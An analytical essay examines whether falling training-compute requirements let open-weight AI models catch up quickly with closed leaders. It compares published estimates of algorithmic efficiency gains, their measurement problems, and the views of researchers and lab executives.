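# Whether the spread of efficient training methods lets open-weight AI models catch up quickly

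## The argument and the terms it uses

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Many writers call such models "open source." The developer may still keep the training data and code private, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Asia Society's notes from a Chinese AI conference, also allows for this in its definition. A closed model stays with its developer or the developer's partners, and customers can only send requests to it. Closed models have usually reached each new level of capability first, and open-weight models have reached it later.

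Several people expect that interval to be short. They reason that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls every year, and that the methods behind the fall do not stay secret. Whether they are right matters commercially, since a customer who can download a good enough model has less reason to rent one. It also matters for safety, because nobody can recall a model's parameters after their release. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) treat the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its wider spread as the period in which governments and companies can prepare defences.

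The developer that first reaches a capability level is the leader at that level, and a developer that reaches it later is a follower. The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model reaching it. Open-weight developers are mostly followers with less computing capacity than the leader, but the definition does not require this. For example, Meta, which spends very heavily on computing, released the parameters of its Llama 2 model in July 2023. If a leader published its parameters on launch day, the lag would be zero even though no follower had learned anything.

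Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a set of methods and data needs to reach a given capability. In a newsletter essay, the research institute Epoch AI prefers to call improvements in this efficiency "software progress", because better training data may account for more of the improvement than better algorithms do.

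Suppose a developer has 10²⁴ FLOP to use for training and discovers a method that halves the compute needed for any given capability. The developer can now train its previous model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or use the full 10²⁴ to train a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old method. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a fixed older method. Halving the compute needed doubles effective compute, and a further, independent halving would double it again.

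Cheaper chips also reduce the cost of training, but they do this by lowering the price of each operation without changing the number of operations. Pilz and colleagues' cost figures combine the two effects. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Part of that fall came from hardware, so a fall in cost is not a measure of algorithmic efficiency.

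### The premises and the objections to them

Written out, the case for rapid catch-up has three premises:

1. The training compute needed for a fixed capability falls fast.
2. The methods behind the fall spread from the developers that find them to the rest of the field.
3. Followers can use these methods with much less compute than the leader has.

The argument's conclusion is that open-weight developers reach the leader's capability soon after the leader does and at a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI's essay states the reasoning conditionally: if efficiency improves very fast and many developers can easily replicate the improvements, one laboratory's breakthrough soon spreads to others. The essay's most worrying example is a model that can help novices build biological weapons and that they could soon afford to train themselves.

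Objections to premise 1 are mostly about measurement. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Developers can also tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it as good at other work. Epoch AI's author still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, which seems fair because quite different methods support that estimate.

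The point about data weakens premise 2 more than premise 1. If better data lets a developer reach the same score with less compute, the compute needed has still fallen. But data is harder to pass on than a change to a model's architecture. A follower can copy an architecture change from a paper, but one that reads about a carefully filtered dataset still has to build or buy its own.

Secrecy is the more familiar objection to premise 2. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that advances were accumulating inside the leading companies and spreading only through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek, estimated that the best Chinese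 developers needed four times the compute of the best foreign ones. He attributed one doubling to weaker model structure and training and the other to less efficient use of data. But he also said that technology has no secrets and that replication merely takes time and money. On that view, secrecy lengthens the diffusion delay, the time between a leader's first use of a method and a follower's working use of it, and the dispute is about how long that delay is.

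Premise 3 fails to the extent that efficiency gains are scale-dependent, meaning that a method saves a larger share of compute in a larger training run. Epoch AI gives the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, as an example. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can therefore gain less from the same method. Followers also have to run experiments to make a borrowed method work. Headline costs tend to leave out these experiments because they cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. So "at a fraction of its cost" may be accurate for that run but much less accurate for the company's overall spending.

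Followers could also catch up through distillation, which does not depend on premise 2. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, and a follower can do this with a leader's model while knowing little about how the leader built it. If followers caught up quickly this way, the forecast would come true for a reason the argument does not give. A leader could obstruct distillation by restricting access to its model.

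### Cheap old capability and a shrinking lag

Even if all three premises are true, followers may not be closing in, because the leader has the new methods too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of any gain in efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, and the performance effect is that a given investment produces more performance. We can write performance as *p* = *f*ₜ(*b*), where *b* is the compute budget and *f*ₜ represents the methods available at time *t*. Progress then means that *f*ₜ₊₁(*b*) is greater than *f*ₜ(*b*) for both the leader's budget and the follower's.

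Suppose a leader has 100 units of training compute and a follower has 10. The compute gap, which is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's, is ten. If efficiency improves tenfold for both and neither buys more chips, the follower's effective compute rises from 10 to 100, so it can train the model that only the leader could train before. The leader's rises from 100 to 1,000. That earlier model now takes a tenth of the training compute it did, but the leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute. If the leader also triples its training compute in the meantime, its effective compute reaches 3,000 and the ratio widens to thirty.

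Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, thinks leaders behave in roughly this way. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he imagines an improvement that lets a developer reach 40% on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. He argues that companies spend as much as before or more, rather than keeping the savings, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. He rejects the idea that "first something is expensive, then it gets cheaper" describes the whole field, since it treats AI as one product of constant quality.

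According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), followers can compete with the leaders only if efficiency gains help developers with little compute much more than those with a lot, since otherwise "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap". That is correct for the ratio but too strict for a lag counted in months. In the example with constant compute, if methods spread at once, the lag is the time efficiency takes to grow tenfold, whether that is a year or six months, even though both sides gain equally. Fast progress can therefore keep the lag short, but the lag shrinks only if efficiency grows faster than before, the compute gap narrows, methods spread sooner, or followers gain from something that leaders cannot use.

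Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling, as matching older models becomes cheaper. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders almost no room to improve. The gap also closes for customers whose tasks an older model already does well enough, even while the best models keep improving at harder work.

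### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The word "progress" also causes confusion, because it can mean two things. Catch-up progress means needing less compute to reach a capability that some model already has. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the least training compute known to reach a fixed capability falls each year. To measure it, a researcher picks a score, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and tracks the lowest training compute so far. Frontier progress means getting more capability from the same compute at the frontier. To measure it, researchers need to know how well old methods would have done with today's amounts of compute. Nobody trained those models, so researchers train small ones and extrapolate. Epoch AI describes one such extrapolation across five orders of magnitude of compute.

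If every new method saved the same share of compute at every scale, and every developer had the same methods, the rates of catch-up and frontier progress would be equal. In practice, a follower avoids some dead ends because it knows the target is reachable, and it can train on the outputs of the model it is chasing. Its compute total then excludes the compute the leader used for that model. Methods that save more compute at larger scales have the opposite effect, favouring whoever has the largest training run. A high catch-up rate is therefore good evidence that existing capabilities now take less compute to reproduce, but much weaker evidence of how fast the leader is pulling ahead.

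### Who expects rapid catch-up, and who doubts it

An early statement of the forecast, now mainly of historical interest, came from inside Google. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer. Sernau wrote it in the weeks after the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model leaked and volunteers began to adapt the model, sometimes for about $100. He argued that Google had "no secret sauce" and that its departing researchers took what they knew to competitors. He predicted that open alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI.

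His evidence did not support such a strong claim. The volunteers were adjusting a model that Meta had already paid to train, so their $100 covered only the adjustments and was weak evidence of what it costs to reach a new level of capability. One of his main examples, the model Vicuna, had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and he himself called the test that rated it equal to Google's chatbot "suspect". Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo when they published it.

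Three years later Dylan Patel co-wrote a paper that comes closer to that claim. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning when a closed model jumps ahead. Competitors then work out what the leader did and reproduce it. By their count, open-weight models have matched the first closed model of each era in half the time they needed in the era before. They are therefore claiming that the lag is shrinking, not only that old capabilities are cheap. But they base this on the opening models of three eras, and do not measure how far open-weight models are behind the current leader when they match the era's first model.

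Leaders of Chinese laboratories are divided. Liang said in 2024 that the advantage of keeping a disruptive technology closed is temporary. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* transcribes a January 2026 panel in Beijing. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said there that he expected Chinese teams to catch up quickly once somebody had proved that a technical path works. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, was more cautious because current projects already used most of the available compute, while OpenAI had chips to spare for exploration. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed.

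Liang founded DeepSeek, the company that people most often cite as proof of catch-up, but by July 2026 he too considered compute the most important factor, if the leaked minutes of an investor meeting are genuine. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, notes that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed them. In the minutes, Liang attributes every American advantage, including talent, to computing power, though he still hopes to cut DeepSeek's lag to between three and six months. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* interprets the same minutes as a forecast that America will keep its lead in capability for now while China drives down the price of intelligence.

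The most systematic doubts come from Epoch AI's newsletter. Its author considers new inventions, replication and training on leaders' outputs, and finds that only the last clearly favours developers with less compute. He guesses that even this narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Amodei accepts premise 1, guessing a rate of about fourfold a year, and regards DeepSeek's low costs as roughly what the existing trend would produce. He was writing to defend American limits on chip exports to China, a policy that has little point if compute does not decide who leads.

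Amodei also disagrees with Cloutier and colleagues about whether catching up gets harder or easier over time, which observation can test. Amodei thought several companies could build good reasoning models in early 2025 only because the new kind of training was still cheap, and that this would end as spending on it grew. Cloutier and colleagues find the reverse, with the gap widest at the start of an era and closing as competitors learn. On their benchmarks, catch-up became faster after Amodei wrote, which counts against him. But they add that they still use Anthropic's closed Fable 5 for their daily work, even though the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher on their composite.

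## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Published estimates of how fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls run from less than twofold a year to about sixtyfold. If a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, the compute needed to match it would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years at threefold a year, and in about seven months at sixtyfold. Reports on AI policy also differ on the rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, based on one 2024 paper, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites three- to sixtyfold.

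Part of this spread is ordinary statistical uncertainty. But a good part arises because researchers measure different quantities and give them the same name.

### Two ways of measuring

The more direct way is to follow the models that set successive records for the least compute used to reach a given score. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of their compute against release date gives the catch-up rate. A fall of one unit a year in the base-10 logarithm means the compute needed falls tenfold a year. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It assumes very little, but each line is fitted to only a handful of models.

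In the other method, researchers fit an equation linking capability, compute and time to data from all the models at once, then calculate the yearly rate from the fitted constants. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of a rise in output that a rise in inputs does not explain. If the equation misjudges how much extra compute raises capability, the estimate of progress will be wrong too, and productivity estimates have the same weakness.

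Both methods need a compute figure, a capability score and a release date for every model. Developers often do not publish the compute figure. Scores are also a problem because models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, and few tests can rank both 2020 and 2025 models.

### Estimates from statistical models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the best-known figure, about threefold a year. Their data end in 2023, so it describes an earlier period. They collected results for 231 language models on three standard bodies of text and judged each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, or fragment of a word. They began with an established scaling law:

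*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and *E* the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The other letters are constants. They then replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a parameter in a 2020 model counts for more than one in a 2015 model. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data.

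The team compared about 90 versions of this equation by testing how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year (1.8 to 6.3). After a recalculation with updated data, Epoch AI reports a much wider interval for the yearly fall, from 1.5 to 64. The estimate covers only pre-training and leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards, including the training in long step-by-step reasoning that spread after 2023.

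*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures capability instead of loss. Because benchmarks are short-lived, it combines 38 of them. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty increases. Fitting this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models puts every model on one scale, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's regularly updated capability score, uses the same approach with different units.

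They then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* · log(*F*) + *b*

The constant *k* is the gain in capability from multiplying compute by a fixed factor, and *b* represents the quality of the methods and data. If two models used the same compute, the more capable one has a higher *b* in the equation. Solving for compute gives log(*F*) = (*C* − *b*)/*k*. If *b* rises by Δ*b* over a year, the logarithm of the compute needed to reach a fixed *C* falls by Δ*b*/*k*, so the compute itself falls by a factor of *e* to the power Δ*b*/*k*.

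To estimate *k*, the team needed models that differed in compute but shared the same methods and data. They had enough data on three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each, and the average *k* was 0.168. With *k* fixed, they could calculate *b* for the other models. Among models that were the most capable of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and *e* to the power 1.77 is about 6, so on this estimate the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year.

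Twelve models from one company are a weak basis for estimating *k*, and the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on it. With the LLaMA 2 family alone, *k* is 0.20 and the compute needed for a given capability falls about fourfold a year. With LLaMA 3.1, *k* is 0.12 and the fall is about twentyfold. A lower *k* means that extra compute raises capability less, so matching a given rise in *b* takes more compute. Across the three families, Ho and colleagues' estimates range from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50 a year. When they followed the models with the highest *b* instead of the most capable ones, they got a faster central estimate of ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. They assumed that progress is equally fast at every scale of compute because they had too little data to test this.

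Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) makes a more basic criticism, which is that the 2024 paper's equation makes efficiency depend only on the date, as if all developers in a given year had equally good methods. In reality, methods differ between developers, and each developer decides how much to scale up after seeing how good its methods are. Suppose that developers with better methods use less data because they can already beat their competitors without more. The sample then includes small training runs with good results, so the regression underestimates the value of data. It attributes gains from larger training datasets to the passage of time, and so overestimates the rate of progress. If the developers with the largest training datasets also have the best methods, the regression underestimates progress instead.

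The error could be large. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when data size and the quality of methods had a correlation of −0.5, and as 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. Whitfill had one clue to the actual size of the error. Experiments that hold methods fixed put the exponent *β*, which describes the returns to more data, at about 0.37, while the 2024 paper estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by *β*, so it could be nine times too high. If that applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of only 1.1 a year, halving about every six years. Whitfill offered this as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, has nevertheless called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's essay.

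Later work answers part of it. The 2025 paper estimates *k* within families of models that share their methods, which removes the confusion from that step. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, went further by giving each major developer its own term in the equation. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After accounting for lasting differences between developers, they found that shared progress had raised effective compute 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year, counting from the middle of their first period to the middle of their last.

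Whitfill's worst case therefore looks unlikely for recent models, although this control is incomplete. A constant term for each developer cannot capture a developer doing better in some years than in others. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer. After adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile turned compute into score 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

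Another study casts doubt on whether the compute needed has fallen much for some tasks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate a boundary, the scores that good models attain at each level of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, the boundary fitted to earlier models also held for later ones, with an error below 2%. It kept advancing only for mathematical reasoning. Taken at face value, a stable boundary means that a strong score on those four tasks took about as much pre-training compute as before. But the boundary is a high quantile, not a maximum, so it could fit well even if a few unusually efficient models lay beyond it, and those models determine the catch-up rate.

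### Following the cheapest model at each level

The highest widely cited estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The post combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. It covers models released from March 2023 to September 2025 and sets a threshold at every five points on the index from 5 to 65. For each threshold with at least two record-setting models, it fits a line through those models.

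The rate of decline varied widely between score thresholds. The compute needed fell about 9-fold a year at a score of 20, 210-fold at 25, 17-fold at 30 and 30,000-fold at 45. The median was 16-fold a year, or a halving every 2.9 months. The author also calculated an average using subjective weights, based partly on how many models had set records at each threshold. That average was 57-fold, the source of the "60×" in the title.

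The median is a better guide than the weighted figure, which depends heavily on the threshold at 45. Without that threshold, the same weights give a fall of about 25-fold a year.

The 30,000-fold rate results from when models happened to be released. Each line starts with the first model to reach a given score, however inefficiently it was trained. For a score of 45, that model was xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less estimated compute. Training methods are unlikely to have improved that much in a week. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year.

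The lines for the lowest thresholds (5, 10, 15 and 20) have a related problem. They start too high because their first point is GPT-4, which scored 21.5. The weaker models before it lack either a score or a compute estimate.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the 2025 benchmark paper, argued that most of the result came from two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Many people regard both as cases of heavy spending on compute to make up for weak methods. When the MIRI author reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he still considered this a significant change from removing two models.

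The author also removed each record-setting model in turn and refitted the lines. The rate never fell below about 8-fold a year at a score of 20, or about 14-fold at 30. At 10, which had only three record-setting models, it ranged from almost no change to ten-million-fold, so that line is almost useless. The better-supported lines suggest a rate near or above tenfold. The 2025 benchmark paper used a version of this method as a secondary check, and Epoch AI lists its result as a central estimate of tenfold, with a range from 2 to 400.

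Data from Mertens and colleagues help explain why this method gives faster rates than the statistical models. They tracked the least compute with which any model had scored 15% on MMLU-Pro after correcting for guessing, a level first passed by January 2023. This minimum fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Spread over two years, those falls come to about 7-fold and 90-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold for the progress that all developers shared. The difference comes from techniques that only some developers have and from individual models that did unusually well for their compute, through skill, specialisation or luck.

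A line through the models that used the least training compute shows what the most efficient developer has achieved, which a typical follower can't expect to match. Errors also make progress look faster, because a model is more likely to count as a record if its training compute is underestimated. The MIRI author found several such mistakes in the source data, which had led early versions of the analysis to give rates of about 200-fold.

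Tuning for benchmarks can also inflate the measured rate, as can test questions leaking into training data over time. The Artificial Analysis index leans towards recent kinds of work, such as using software tools over many steps, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Older models therefore look worse on it than they did on the tasks of their day. The author replies that people care about today's tasks. That is a fair defence for someone who wants to know what a cheap model will soon be able to do, but it is less convincing as evidence that a new model matches an old one in general. Anson Ho guesses that tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since some of the gains carry over to other work.

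### Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

The MIRI author checked the trend against two of Alibaba's models. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by 6 gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 8.6 × 10²⁴ with a 10% allowance for post-training. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train and outperforms the older model when it reasons at length before answering.

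That is an elevenfold saving in seven and a half months, or about 46-fold a year. At the weighted trend of 57-fold a year, the same saving would take 7.1 months, which is close to the actual time. But the author chose the pair partly because both models were among the most efficient of their time, so the comparison illustrates the fast end of the range and adds little independent support for the trend.

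Reasoning also complicates the comparison between the two models, because part of the apparent efficiency gain is computation shifted from training to use. On the Artificial Analysis index, the newer model generated about 60 million tokens and the older one 8.5 million. At the prices the author considered most suitable, the newer model's run cost about $38 and the older one's $3.40. Alibaba used one-eleventh of the compute to train the newer model, which scored better, but running it on the index cost about eleven times as much.

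It is only part of the explanation, though. The author also compared the two base models, as they were before Alibaba trained them to follow instructions or reason, and found their capabilities very close, so some large saving in pre-training must be real.

Shah and the MIRI author disagree about how much the running cost matters. The MIRI author is concerned with misuse, where costs are small compared with the damage. One study of AI-written cyberattacks put the cost at about $24 per successful exploit. Shah thinks it is more useful to consider work that is only now becoming economic for AI, where running costs do matter. His point is more relevant to open-weight developers competing for customers, because a model that is cheap to train but expensive to run may save its users nothing.

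The compute figures also mostly leave out post-training. According to the MIRI analysis, post-training probably adds less than 10% for the vast majority of the models it covers, but Grok 4 used much more. If developers spend a growing share of their compute on post-training, the figures for new models are too low and the measured fall is too steep. The 2024 estimate understates the fall because it counts none of the improvement from post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on two science and mathematics benchmarks. Developers have published too little about post-training compute for anyone to turn this into a yearly trend.

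### Prices and small training runs

The cost of running models provides separate evidence. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so the totals include the cost of reasoning models' long answers. Their largest sample, on the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, had 138 prices for 93 models. They regressed the logarithm of the price on the score and the date, keeping only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price of a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year.

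Competition and cheaper chips explain some of that fall. To reduce the effect of competition, the estimate uses only open-weight models, which any company can host and which should therefore sell for little more than the cost of the computing. Dividing by the yearly fall in hardware prices then leaves a fall of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and treats its closeness to the 2024 pre-training estimate as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree.

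Price declines seem to overstate how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual so that it costs less to run. This uses more training compute to reduce inference compute, the computation a model uses when answering requests, so the price of using the model can fall while its training compute does not. The average price decline also covers widely different rates. Among all models, open and closed, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

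*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this threefold figure with the 2024 estimate and Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. The three figures correspond to halving times of seven and a half, eight and six months, respectively. Their agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the first describes the price of running models in 2024 and 2025, the second describes the loss of models up to 2023, and the third is an executive's impression.

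Controlled training runs avoid many of these problems, which is why Whitfill recommends experiments. The best public data come from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a language model to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The main track uses a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026 (METR, 2026). These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

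Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimated the number of operations behind each record in the competition. Nearly all of the improvement came from needing fewer operations, while faster use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1. He treats the competition as a stand-in for progress on GPT-2-style models between 2019 and 2026, which gives an improvement of 1.6-fold a year. If the same improvement is spread over only the competition's 22 months, the rate is about 6.5-fold a year. The longer period seems more reasonable, because the contestants started from a 2019 design and could draw on years of published research.

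The speedrun's rules hold the data and the model's size constant. Adding Gundlach's rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the total gain from about 30-fold to 300-fold and the yearly rate to about 2.2-fold, but this allowance relies on uncertain accounts of how OpenAI trained GPT-2. The speedrun's improvements also worked on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with slightly smaller gains, but the speedrun's founder says some are unlikely to work on larger models. METR cautions that training at this size probably differs greatly from training models with over 100 billion parameters.

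The cost of reproducing GPT-2 has also fallen. OpenAI trained the largest version in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, for about $43,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. In January 2026, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), he reported beating its score on a collection of 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training, for about $73. He calculated that the cost had fallen 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. By early March contributors had reduced the time to 2.02 hours. The last reduction, from 2.76 hours, came from switching to a different training dataset.

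These figures are costs, so they also reflect cheaper computing. Gundlach estimates that the price of an operation fell roughly tenfold between the chips OpenAI used for GPT-2 and the H100. Dividing the 600-fold saving by ten leaves a factor of 60 over seven years, or about 1.8-fold a year. That remainder includes better methods, better data and fuller use of the chips, and it is well below most estimates from large models. The experiments don't capture gains that appear only at larger scale, and GPT-2 predates most of the post-training methods that raise current models' scores. So although the experiments are good evidence that pre-training has become more efficient, they are poor evidence of how fast followers can reproduce a recent model.

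### Overall estimates and a forecast

In a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability, including post-training compute, falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. One case he considered was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. He inferred a rate of two- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 and other OpenAI models that do not reason at length.

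He was uneasy about his own figure of tenfold a year. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of a million, which is hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of the reduction. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, which collects the institute's work on the subject, lists no later estimate of the yearly rate.

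The MIRI author's overall view was also lower than the post's headline, at twentyfold a year with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

| Source | What falls | Period of data | Fall per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a fixed loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a fixed capability | To 2025 | 6-fold | 1–50 |
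| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed score, shared progress only | 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold | Not stated |
| MIRI, median | Least training compute for a fixed score | 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2–30,000 across thresholds |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference cost, after hardware and competition | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |
| Gundlach | Training compute at GPT-2 scale, fixed data | 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold | Not stated |
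| Epoch AI, best guess | Training compute, with post-training | Judgement | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) |
| MIRI, overall view | Least training compute for a fixed score | Judgement | 20-fold | 2–200 (80%) |

The evidence better supports an estimate that the compute a typical developer needs for a given capability falls three- to fourfold a year. A rate of about tenfold a year is more plausible for the least compute anyone has used to match an earlier benchmark score, though part of that drop reflects tuning and longer reasoning. The second rate is more relevant to the forecast of rapid catch-up, which requires only one efficient follower, provided that the benchmark score fairly measures what users want.

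The MIRI author also made a prediction that could test the higher figures. DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The author predicted that within a year somebody would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, one-twentieth as much, and gave an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

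Shah replied with a forecast of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a nearly thirteenfold fall, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. The two forecasts were close, although the forecasters had argued at length about the method. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress, but he expected the measured fall to overstate the real one.

The date has passed, and nobody appears to have published the outcome. Scoring the forecasts would require a reliable estimate of the least compute any model used to reach 65. That score would also have to be comparable with 2025 scores, but the MIRI author expected Artificial Analysis to change the benchmarks in its index.

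## Which efficiency gains a developer with less compute can use

Scale-dependent improvements such as the Transformer save a smaller share of compute for a developer with less of it. Most estimates of yearly progress instead assume that a better method saves every developer the same share.

### Parallel and steeper curves

A scaling curve plots a model's loss against its training compute. The loss can't fall below some floor *E*, and the part above the floor shrinks as a power of the compute *C*:

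*L* − *E* = *A* · *C*⁻ᵃ

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and a larger exponent *a* makes it steeper. Some new methods lower *A* without changing *a*, which shifts the line to the left. These methods save the same fraction of compute at every scale, so one that halves the compute needed at 10²⁰ FLOP also halves it at 10²⁵.

Other methods make the line steeper by raising the exponent from *a* to *b*, so the two lines move apart as compute grows. To match a model trained by the new method with compute *C*, a developer using the old method needs compute proportional to *C* to the power *b*/*a*. Dividing that by *C* gives the saving, which is proportional to *C* to the power (*b*/*a* − 1).

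Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated both exponents for the biggest change of architecture in language modelling. Before the Transformer, leading language models were usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time. They fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer, so *b*/*a* is about 1.39 and the Transformer's saving grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute still saves a lot by switching, but its saving is less than half the leader's.

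### The experiments on old and new architectures

One study investigated the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. It took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17 and a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, while the choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%. The newer optimizer and the newer position of the normalisation step each cut it by a factor of about 1.9.

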